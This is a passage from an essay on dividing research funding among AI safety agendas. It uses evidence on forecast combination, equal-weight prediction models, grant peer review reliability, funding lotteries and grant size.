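Grouping by what could go wrong gives the funder a better reason for the boundaries. Two agendas belong together if the same discovery would sink both. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions and training models to reason in ways that people can follow, for example, would both lose much of their value if the written reasoning didn't reflect what the model was really doing. This applies the idea behind covariance to research. Take the six agendas again and suppose that their payoffs are equally uncertain, that the three kinds of interpretability have a correlation of ρ with one another, and that everything else is uncorrelated. The split with the lowest variance gives interpretability a combined share of

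1/(2 + 2ρ).

If the three parts succeed or fail independently, this is 50%, the same as counting them separately. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 25%, the same as counting them as one. At a correlation of 0.5, it is a third. The two lists therefore give the ends of a range, and where the funder falls within it depends on how much they expect the parts to fail together.

A funder has no past returns from which to estimate these correlations, so has to infer them from arguments about the research. That may still be easier than guessing payoffs, since papers often state what their methods assume. The 2025 team provide some material for this by tagging each agenda with its research approach, how optimistic its assumptions are, and their best guess about which alignment problems it would help with if it succeeded. However, two agendas with the same aim can rest on quite different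 assumptions, so grouping by aim may combine projects that a cautious funder would want to count separately. A funder who cares only about the expected total benefit, and not its variance, has less reason to use correlations.

Screening the options first, as the savers did with their funds, brings back the most judgment, because every agenda the funder rejects gets a share of zero. If a funder picks 10 agendas out of 70 and splits the budget equally among them, the tenth gets 10% and the eleventh gets nothing, even if the funder could barely tell them apart. A light screen that removes only plainly hopeless agendas is much safer, since the funder needs to be confident only about a few bad cases and doesn't have to rank the rest. Neither kind of screen removes duplicates, so three of the ten chosen agendas could still be interpretability under different names.

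Every published list has also been filtered in some way. The 2025 team left out policy, misuse and several other subjects, and put agendas with no public output that year at the bottom. They acknowledge that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems." An equal split over their list would give nothing to research that is too early or too vague to have produced a paper.

A funder can also work out the shares under several reasonable lists before choosing one, to see which shares depend on the grouping. Interpretability gets 25% on one list and 50% on the other, and a funder who can't decide between them could use the average, 37.5%, though that figure also depends on which lists the funder compared. Comparing lists can help with probability estimates too. If the simple model above held exactly, the answers of 30% with two entries and 15% with five would be enough to recover the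 underlying belief of 10%, but real people are less consistent and may remember their first answer.

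## Combined forecasts and equally weighted predictors

Someone combining several forecasts of the same quantity also has to choose between equal weights, which give a plain average, and estimated weights, which favor the forecasters who have been more accurate. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, recount that Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition in 1906 and found their average remarkably close to the truth.

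Galton's average counted every guess equally. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) showed how to calculate better weights. It weighted two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers using their past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set alone. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) credits Reid with similar work at about the same time.

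### Two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters are both right on average, their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the first gets a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error follows the same formula as the variance of a two-asset portfolio. It is lowest at

w\* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With more forecasters, the best weights are those of a minimum-variance portfolio, with forecast errors in place of returns. The method assumes that every forecast is right on average, so it has no counterpart to expected returns, which cause most of the estimation problems in finance. Estimated weights should therefore be more likely to beat equal weights here than in finance.

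But the plain average is often more accurate than an optimized combination. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson named this repeated finding the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

Equal weights do well partly because the best weights often improve on them very little. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined variance of 0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.600. Equal weights give 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.625, about 4% more. Either combination is much better than the more accurate forecaster alone, whose variance is 1.

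The other part is that someone has to estimate the weights. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the error in weights estimated from a limited number of past forecasts. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out the theory. In their simplest case, the estimated weight is right on average and its error is unrelated to the current forecasts. Estimation then adds

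var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

to the variance of the combination, where y₁ and y₂ are the two forecasts. In the example, the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 2.5. If the estimated weight typically misses 0.6 by 0.1, estimation adds 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025, which cancels the whole gain. Setting the weight to 0.5 without looking at any data also misses by 0.1, and costs the same.

In practice, the weights and the forecasts often depend on the same data. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if each forecast is unbiased, and may be less accurate than a single forecast.

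How many past forecasts does it take to estimate the weights well enough? The best weights are the coefficients of a regression, so standard regression theory gives an answer. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated from one period to the next, estimating the weights of N forecasters from n past periods raises the variance above its minimum by an average of

(N − 1)/(n − N).

For two forecasters this is 1/(n − 2). In the example, equal weighting raises the error variance by 0.025/0.600, or 1/24, so estimating the weights does better only with more than 26 past periods. The threshold would be 442 periods if the second forecaster's error variance were 1.1 instead of 1.5, and 10 if it were 2. As with the 3,000 months in the portfolio case, a long history is necessary mainly when the optimal weights would be only slightly better than equal ones.

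Adding forecasters makes the weights much harder to estimate. With 20 forecasters and 15 years of quarterly forecasts, the formula gives 19/40, so estimating the weights raises the variance by 48% on average. Equal weights would do worse only if they raised the variance by more than that.

### Correlated errors

Economic forecasters mostly use the same data and similar methods, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the two errors in the example had a correlation of 0.9, the best weights would be about 135% and −35%, similar to the long and short positions in the portfolio of two near-identical assets. Claeskens and colleagues show that one weight is negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.82 here.

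Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecaster by the inverse of their mean squared error. Bates and Granger had already suggested this, and Wang and colleagues cite two larger studies, from 1974 and 1983, in which it worked better than using the correlations. Stock and Watson generalize the method by raising the mean squared error to a power k before inverting it, where k works like η in the volatility-timing rule for portfolios.

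Claeskens and colleagues compared equal weights, inverse-error weights and the full formula in a simulation. They made two forecasts of the next value of an artificial series, one from its latest value and one from the value before that, and estimated the weights from 30 observations. They repeated this a million times for each of 26 versions of the series.

In 13 of the versions, the two forecasts were equally accurate, and the full formula gave a variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weighting, close to the 1/28 that regression theory predicts. Inverse-error weights gave a variance at most about 1% higher than equal weighting. In the other 13, where the forecasts mostly differed in accuracy, the full formula lowered the variance by up to 16%, from 2.71 to 2.28. In that case, inverse-error weights lowered it to 2.32.

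Claeskens and colleagues say that estimated weights generally did better than equal ones in this second group. Inverse-error weights did, winning in 10 of the 13 versions and losing by less than half a percent in the rest, but the full formula lost in 7. Inverse-error weights, which roughly correct for accuracy, were therefore the safest choice. They did nearly as well as the full formula when the forecasters really differed and lost very little when they didn't.

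Ignoring correlations can also reduce accuracy. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.5, the plain average is less accurate than the better forecaster alone once the correlation exceeds 0.61, because the errors no longer cancel enough to make up for including the worse forecaster. At a correlation of 0.9, the average has a variance of 1.18. Inverse-error weights reduce this only to 1.13, which is still higher than the better forecaster's 1.00. If the errors are independent, the average is less accurate than the better forecaster only when one forecaster's variance is more than three times the other's.

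*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a rival explanation. It argues that when two combinations use the same forecasting models and differ only in their weights, random variation in the models can easily overwhelm the effect of the weights. To a first approximation, error in estimating the weights adds nothing to the sampling variation in the usual test of which combination is better.

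The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. With a fixed number of forecasters, the loss from estimating weights is roughly inversely proportional to the number of past periods. Random variation in measured accuracy falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The loss is therefore too small to notice with two forecasters and a long history, but with 20 forecasters and 60 quarters it is 48%, which would be easy to detect.

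### Competitions and surveys

The evidence from real forecasts is broad, but much of it concerns whether to combine forecasts rather than how to weight them. In the first of Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, published in 1982, a simple average beat the individual forecasting methods across 1,001 series. That is a good reason to combine forecasts, but it is little evidence on whether the weights should be equal. Wang and colleagues report that in the later M4 competition, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts (single numbers without a range). Some more elaborate entries therefore beat a plain average on the yearly data, but most didn't.

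Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, made a more direct comparison using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They tried weights based on past performance, regression weights, weights shrunk with Bayesian methods, and averages that leave out extreme forecasts. Few beat the simple average for economic growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. They concluded there was "only a very modest case" for anything other than equal weighting (quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026).

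Smith and Wallis re-examined an example from Stock and Watson in which the simple average had beaten estimated weights, and judged the difference too small to matter in practice. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) interprets their analysis to mean that the simple average can win if the best weights are close to equal. In cases of the puzzle, then, the two methods often perform almost equally well, and the simplicity of the average is a good enough reason to use it.

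*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists changes in the economy as a second cause of unstable weights. A forecaster who did well in calm years, for example, may do badly in a recession. Using only recent errors lets the weights adapt but leaves fewer observations for estimating them.

Several of the methods that Wang and colleagues review use past performance more cautiously. Two studies from 1992 found that regression weights with no negative values were at least as accurate as the simple average. Diebold and Shin (2019) first drop some forecasters, then shrink the remaining weights towards equality. Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006) sort forecasters into groups by past accuracy, average within each group, and estimate weights only for the groups. Like Tu and Zhou's mixed portfolios, these methods estimate fewer quantities or rely less on each estimate.

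Neural networks that combine forecasts nonlinearly have also beaten the simple average in published tests. But Wang and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from fewer than ten series, which the researchers may have hand-picked. The portfolio rules that won on a few popular datasets have the same problem.

The simple average remained the usual benchmark in 2025 and 2026. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) looks for better weights for analysts' forecasts of company earnings, where the published consensus is typically the simple average of all available estimates. It notes that some optimally weighted combinations have a lower variance than the equally weighted one. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) tries to learn weights from current forecasts as well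 as past ones.

Weighting is even harder when forecasters come and go. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a paper on inflation surveys, explains that most advanced methods can't be applied when the panel's membership changes. An institution can average whatever forecasts it has, fill in the missing ones by a simple rule such as repeating the forecaster's last answer, or estimate weights from an incomplete record. A newcomer has no record, so a performance-based method has to assume something about their accuracy, while a plain average can include them immediately.

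Equal weighting also relies on an assumption. Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that a simple average treats the forecasts as exchangeable, like the assets with swapped names in Noguer i Alonso's argument for 1/N. That is reasonable for a panel of professionals with similar training, but not for one that includes someone who has never looked at the data. Wang and colleagues emphasize that a simple average depends on which forecasts go into it, because inaccurate ones make it worse and near-copies add almost nothing.

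### Predicting from several cues

The same question arises when someone predicts an outcome from several facts, or cues, such as a student's future grades from test scores, past grades and references. Regression chooses the weights that best fit past cases. An alternative is to put the cues on a common scale, by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then add them up.

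Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared the two methods with human judgment in five studies. In the first, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychosis from neurosis in 861 patients, using 11 scores from a personality test. In the second and third, students at Illinois and at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students from 10 cues. The fourth used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how faculty would later rate 111 graduate students. In the fifth, an artificial task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade.

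The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes. For "random weights", Dawes and a colleague chose the sign of each cue's weight and drew its size at random, 10,000 times. The tested regression was judged on cases not used to estimate its weights. The last column shows the best fit in hindsight.

| | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested | Regression, hindsight |
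|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average human judge every time, and even random weights did at least as well as the average judge. The comparison with regression is closer. Equal weights beat regression on grades and faculty ratings, but the two rows on grades use the same students, so they count as one win. The gap on grades is only 0.03, and the larger gap on faculty ratings could partly be chance because it is based on 111 students.

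Regression predicted clearly better than equal weights in the largest sample, explaining 21% of the variation between patients compared with 12%. That study had 78 patients per cue, while the study of grades had nine students per cue. This fits Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per cue before it beats equal weights on new cases.

Dawes attributes the success of equal weights to what he calls a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions as the best ones. If X and Y are two uncorrelated cues, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation between the sums rises to 0.93 if the cues have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to 0.50 if the cues have a correlation of −0.5. The choice of weights therefore matters much more when cues are negatively correlated.

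### Why the loss is small

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) calculates how much accuracy a linear model loses when its coefficients are wrong. With a single standardized predictor, the share of the outcome's variance lost by using the wrong coefficient is the square of the error. If the right coefficient is 0.9, any value between 0.8 and 1.0 loses at most 1% of the variance. The loss from errors in portfolio and forecast weights is also quadratic, so small mistakes in those weights do little harm.

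Wainer then considers k independent cues whose true coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and gives each a weight of 0.5. He puts the expected loss at less than k/96 of the outcome's variance. The correct figure is twice that, k/48, because the average squared distance of the coefficients from 0.5 is 1/48. The loss is still small. For three cues, equal weights lose about 6% of the variance, out of the 81% that the true coefficients would explain on average.

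The theorem also covers fewer situations than it appears to. It applies only to a few strong cues, because four independent cues with coefficients of 0.5 would already predict the outcome perfectly. Wainer notes that the result holds for any interval of the same width, but the loss can then be a much larger share of what the cues could explain. If the coefficients lie between 0 and 0.5, the loss of 1/48 per cue is a quarter of what an average cue explains. If they lie between −0.25 and 0.25, so that the direction of each cue's effect is unknown, the best equal weight is zero, which loses all of what the cues could explain.

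Wainer concludes that unequal weights are very rarely worth using for prediction, even with a large sample. He says that Einhorn and Hogarth, who studied equal weights in 1975, did not go as far, since they withheld support for equal weights when a large sample showed that the weights really differed. The study of 861 patients favors Einhorn and Hogarth's position.

### Knowing which cues matter

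Equal weighting relies on already knowing which cues matter and in which direction. Suppose four independent cues each have a correlation of 0.3 with an outcome, so that their sum has a correlation of 0.6 with it. If one cue is subtracted by mistake, the correlation falls to 0.3, and if two are, it falls to zero. Adding four irrelevant cues to the original sum lowers the correlation from 0.6 to 0.42. In this example, choosing the wrong cues or directions lowers the correlation far more than any moderate error in the weights.

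Both authors state this condition. Wainer would discard any cue whose direction is unknown, and suggests running a regression to find cues that contribute little or point the wrong way. But dropping cues based on that regression uses outcome data to set their weights to zero, so the method then involves estimation.

Dawes leaves the choice of cues to experts, whom he considers much better at knowing what to look for than at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated each case's overall severity. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they coded did.

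He also recommends equal weights where nobody can measure the outcome. An admissions committee may want students who will flourish professionally, which it can't observe for at least 20 years and can hardly define. Without outcome data the committee can't run a regression, but it can still add up test scores, grades and references. If one of these doesn't predict success, or predicts failure, the committee will have no data to reveal the mistake.

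Dawes's example of a public decision also depended on the choice of cues. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and the two sides couldn't agree on what mattered most. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on their ability to stop an attacker, their likelihood of causing serious injury, and their risk to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman then weighted these criteria equally and found a bullet that did better than the existing one on all three, and the city adopted it.

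However, the ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weighting gave two-thirds of the total weight to nearly a single consideration. Counting one research agenda three times creates the same problem. Only eight bullets were not clearly inferior to some other bullet, and Dawes points out that any set of weights would have picked one of them, so this double counting probably did little harm in Denver.

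## Research grants: reviewers' scores, lotteries and equal shares

Research funders are in much the same position as Dawes's admissions committee, because a project's results may take years to appear and are hard to measure. But funders have kept records for decades, and researchers have used them to study how noisy reviewers' judgments are and how well they predict a project's results. This makes grants the closest tested parallel to funding AI safety research, where funders also choose among projects with uncertain payoffs and rely mostly on expert opinion to estimate them.

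### How far reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They collected ratings and written critiques from 43 reviewers on 25 applications and found no agreement among them about quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on the research in it.

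Discussion can hide this problem. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 between individual reviewers. After the reviewers had met, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Each panel had reached a consensus through discussion that the other panels didn't share, so a funder who saw only one panel's scores would have thought them fairly reliable.

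These proposals were all quite good. The NIH had funded every one, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers might agree much more about a mixture of good and bad proposals, though agreement was also low in an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded.

Reviewers agree more at some funders than at others. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers.

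*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers in a European Union program and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will agree closely, even if they can't rank the proposals reliably.

Nobody has found an easy way to raise agreement among reviewers. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They found mostly small effects from the factors they examined, which included reviewers' experience and expertise, the research area and the depth of the review.

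### Two committees, the same papers

Machine-learning conferences have run the clearest tests of whether a second review would reach the same decision. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the experiment they ran in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS, a leading conference. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

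*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 with 882 papers. The reviewers didn't know that a second committee had the same paper. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with an expected 35.1% if they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate. The 23.0% slightly understates disagreement because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Without those papers, the figure is 26.6%.

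Committees also noted which decisions were borderline, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could estimate what would have happened with a higher or lower bar:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, with random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for special presentation | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All but the borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
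| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Borderline rejections added | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

At the most selective threshold, the two committees agreed little more than they would have by chance. One picked 29 papers and the other 25, with only 3 in common. A funder who supports only the top 3% of proposals would probably face a similar problem.

Some of this disagreement does no harm, because it doesn't matter which of two equally good papers gets in. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the split decisions, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement between the committees. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

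The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. So if one committee scores a paper a point above average, the other typically scores it about 0.6 points above average. With three reviewers per committee, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between two individual reviewers.

Cortes and Lawrence give a higher estimate, that reviewers share about half of what goes into a score after adjusting for how harshly each one marks. If that were right, the committees' average scores would have had a correlation of about 0.75 with three independent reviewers each. The shared half may include opinions that reviewers on the same committee picked up from one another, as reviewers on the NIH panels did.

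Newer data support the lower figure. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from 2017 to 2025. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed on the order 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, this implies a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers' scores. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews for another conference, ICLR, over the same years. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation matches the 23.0% disagreement that NeurIPS measured in 2021.

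The large conferences have since turned to studying reviewers' use of large language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports on a randomized experiment on this at ICML, and NeurIPS planned its own for 2026.

### Do better scores predict better results?

Reviewers could disagree a lot and still be right on average. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this on 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is best. Li and Agha compared grants from the same year and field whose applicants had similar records. Grants that scored about 10 points worse had, on average, 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. Reviewers therefore seem to know something that an applicant's CV doesn't show.

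Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 of these grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Scores explained less than 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant with above-median citations was compared with one below the median, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

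The two results are compatible because citations vary enormously between individual grants, so averages can differ a lot by score even though the score explains little of the variation. Fang and colleagues also found that each additional point of the score was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, or almost 100 fewer for a 10-point difference, when the median grant had about 128. Part of this may reflect changes in citation habits, but Li and Agha still found a substantial effect when comparing grants from the same year and field.

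Fang's result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09, near the top of the range that Allen and colleagues considered realistic for forecasts of stock returns. An agency with thousands of grants could gain a good deal from using such scores. A funder choosing ten projects would gain as much per project on average, but differences due to luck would usually be much larger than the gain.

### What funded projects can't show

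Both studies cover only funded grants, which makes the scores look less informative than they are. Basketball players provide a familiar example. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts much less among professionals, because they are nearly all tall. Suppose that scores and results have a correlation of ρ among all applicants, and that the standard deviation of the scores among funded applicants is a fraction u of what it is among all of them. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, the correlation among funded applicants is

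ρu/√(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

If scores follow a bell curve and the funder supports the top fifth, u is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.4 among all applicants then falls to 0.2 among the funded ones. Correcting Fang's 0.09 in the same way would give about 0.19 among all applicants. That is still weak, so selection explains only part of why the scores predict poorly.

Grants funded despite poor scores create a second distortion. About 1% of Li and Agha's grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. Program officers had presumably seen strengths in those proposals that the reviewers had missed. When a funder accepts low-scoring projects only if they have some other strength, the scores will look useless or even misleading among the projects it accepts.

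The same problem affects a well-known conclusion from NeurIPS. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores from 2014 with the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which could be chance, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

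But the accepted papers also had a narrower range of scores. If the correlation were 0.25 across all submissions, the formula would give about 0.13 among accepted papers and 0.19 among rejected ones. Both are within two standard errors of the correlations Cortes and Lawrence found, so the reviewers may have been about equally informative throughout. Li and Agha's results even suggest that reviewers are better at judging the strongest work, since scores mattered most among the very best grants and didn't help to identify work that few people would cite.

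More reviewers would not solve the problem. A score's correlation with results can't exceed the square root of its correlation with a second, independent score. The correlation between NeurIPS committees was 0.59, so the limit there is about 0.77. Eliminating all the noise in the scores would raise a predictive correlation of 0.2 only to about 0.26. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in how research turns out, or in citations as a measure of its value. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, and predicted them better than quality scores did. They suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written.

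### Lotteries

If scores give so little information about the better proposals, a funder could stop ranking them. Fang and Casadevall argue in *Research Funding* (2016) for a modified lottery, in which reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough and the funder draws the winners from those at random. Fang and colleagues suggest a draw among the top 20%.

A lottery gives each proposal an equal chance instead of an equal amount. Suppose 20 proposals are good enough to fund, each asking for $1 million, and the funder has $10 million. An equal split gives each project half of what it needs, while a lottery funds ten in full. If a project's benefit grows with the square root of its funding, the equal split produces 41% more total benefit. If a half-funded project can't hire anyone and produces nothing, the lottery is much better.

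A lottery ignores reviewers' scores, but the scores contain little information. By Fang and colleagues' figures, an agency that funded the best-scoring half of the grants in their sample would pick 58% of those with above-median citations, compared with 50% on average for a lottery. The agency would have to weigh this difference against the time reviewers spend on fine rankings. It could also fund the few top proposals without a lottery, since grants with scores of 2 or better produced significantly more citations than the rest.

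There is much less evidence about how lotteries work in practice. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses one for its Explorer Grants, which Fang and colleagues mention as a precedent without giving any results. The council's use of a lottery doesn't show that lotteries choose better research. A lottery does make reviewers' scores easier to test. If reviewers score every proposal before the draw, the winners' scores will cover the whole range above the bar, and the funder can see whether projects with better scores did better.

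### Equal shares for every researcher

Some critics would abolish the competition and divide the money equally among all qualified researchers. The usual objection is that nobody would get enough to do anything useful. Vaesen and Katzav (2017), in *How much would each researcher receive*, address this objection by estimating each researcher's equal share of the government money that researchers in the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom now compete for. For the Netherlands, they also calculate different shares for cheap and expensive fields, which departs from 1/N.

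How an equal split would work depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. The NIH had a budget of roughly $30 billion when Li and Agha wrote, and more than 80% went to outside institutions. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, the NIH supports more than 300,000 full-time scientists. An equal split would give each of them about $80,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for much beyond a salary. If only the leaders of research groups counted, and there were one for every five scientists, each leader would get about $400,000. Average output per dollar might be similar under both splits, but splitting the money among all scientists would leave it to individuals to pool their shares.

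Abolishing the competition would also save the cost of running it. Gordon and Poulin argued in 2009 that Canada's science council spent more on reviewing grants than it would cost to give every qualified researcher a basic grant. The savings don't depend on how well reviewers choose, but an agency would still have to decide who is qualified.

### Many small grants or a few large ones

Equal shares would do least harm if large grants produced little more than small ones. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 24 of which had data on funding and research performance. Nineteen of those 24 compared grants of different sizes. In 17, larger grants had a negative effect, no clear effect, or returns that flattened or diminished above some level. The other two found positive effects but didn't test whether returns diminished.

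Counting studies this way makes the evidence look more uniform than it is, because "no effect" and "diminishing returns" have different implications for a funder. The funding level at which returns diminish also varies. At one NIH institute, output per lab fell once funding exceeded about $750,000, while at another, returns on basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million. The studies also measure funding in different ways, and 10 of the 24 report only simple correlations.

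Selection could bias such correlations in either direction. Strong researchers tend to win large grants, which makes large grants look more productive than they are. If returns still appear to flatten, the true returns probably flatten more. But large grants also go to expensive work, such as clinical trials, which produces fewer papers per dollar. Smaller grants wouldn't make that work cheaper, yet a plot of papers against dollars would look as if returns were diminishing.

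A few studies come closer to separating the effect of funding from the effect of selection. Fedderke and Goldschmidt compared holders of well-funded research chairs in South Africa with similar researchers who had no chair. Each additional publication cost 22 times as much for the chairholders. Matching can't remove unrecorded differences between the groups, but such a large gap is hard to explain by selection alone.

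Langfeldt and colleagues studied 12 Scandinavian research centers for five years before and after they received large grants, and found that the money added less for groups that were already excellent. Comparing a group with its own past avoids some selection effects but introduces another, because a committee tends to pick groups that have just had an unusually good period, and these groups will often do less well afterwards, whatever they receive.

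Danthi and colleagues compared 458 ordinary grants from an NIH institute with 165 that it funded outside its usual cutoff, using money from the 2009 US economic stimulus. The median size was $1.87 million for the ordinary grants and $1.03 million for the stimulus grants, but citation impact per million dollars was similar. This suggests constant returns over that range, unless the larger grants, which had also scored better with reviewers, funded better proposals. If they did, diminishing returns could have canceled the advantage of those proposals.

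So returns probably diminish at high levels of funding, but these studies don't establish how quickly, or whether very small grants would work. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) proposes a compromise. A funder would keep its largest grants, add a second type up to half the size, and split its budget equally between the two. Money that now pays for 100 large grants would pay for 50 large and at least 100 smaller ones. Almost all applicants now ask for close to the maximum. Under the proposal, those who needed less would have a reason to ask for less, because their chances would be better.

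### A low bar and light weights

Screening out weak proposals has better support than giving everyone an equal share, as long as the bar is low. Suppose that two committees' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.58, close to the NeurIPS figures. If the first committee keeps only its top fifth, it rejects about 52% of the proposals that the second would put in its own top fifth. It rejects 17% of them if it cuts its bottom half, and 4% if it cuts only its bottom quarter, which still leaves a third more money for each remaining proposal. A lottery among the top 20% would therefore keep much of the arbitrariness, because the committee's scores still decide which proposals enter it.

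*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top ones. Some of this gap is automatic, because reviewers who reject most proposals will often agree on rejections even if they choose at random. The figures therefore support screening less strongly than they seem to. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee confirmed 85% of rejections, but random decisions would have confirmed 77%.

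Among the proposals that pass, a funder should use the scores but shrink them heavily toward the average. Take two projects that reviewers value at 12 and 8, in a field where the average is 10, and suppose again that the benefit grows with the square root of the money. The best shares are proportional to the square of each project's value, so taking the scores at face value gives a 69/31 split. If the scores have a correlation of 0.2 with true value, and true values are as spread out as the scores, the funder should keep only a fifth of each project's distance from the average. This changes the values to 10.4 and 9.6 and the split to 54/46.

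This near-equal split depends on how much projects really differ. If their true values were three times as spread out as the scores, the same correlation would justify keeping three-fifths of the distance, for a 62/38 split. Citations suggest the differences can be large. In Li and Agha's data, the median grant received 116 citations and the average grant 291, because a few projects did far better than the rest.

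## AI safety agendas: how effort is spread and how well payoffs can be guessed

Funders of AI safety research have much less evidence than the NIH, which could at least compare reviewers' scores with decades of citations. These funders have expert opinion, arguments about what future AI systems will be like, and a few early results.

### Where the people are

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed picture of the field. It lists about 70 agendas and gives rough staff estimates for 64 of them, in full-time equivalents. The table below groups these 64 agendas, using the midpoint of each estimated range, or the lower limit for open-ended estimates such as "100+".

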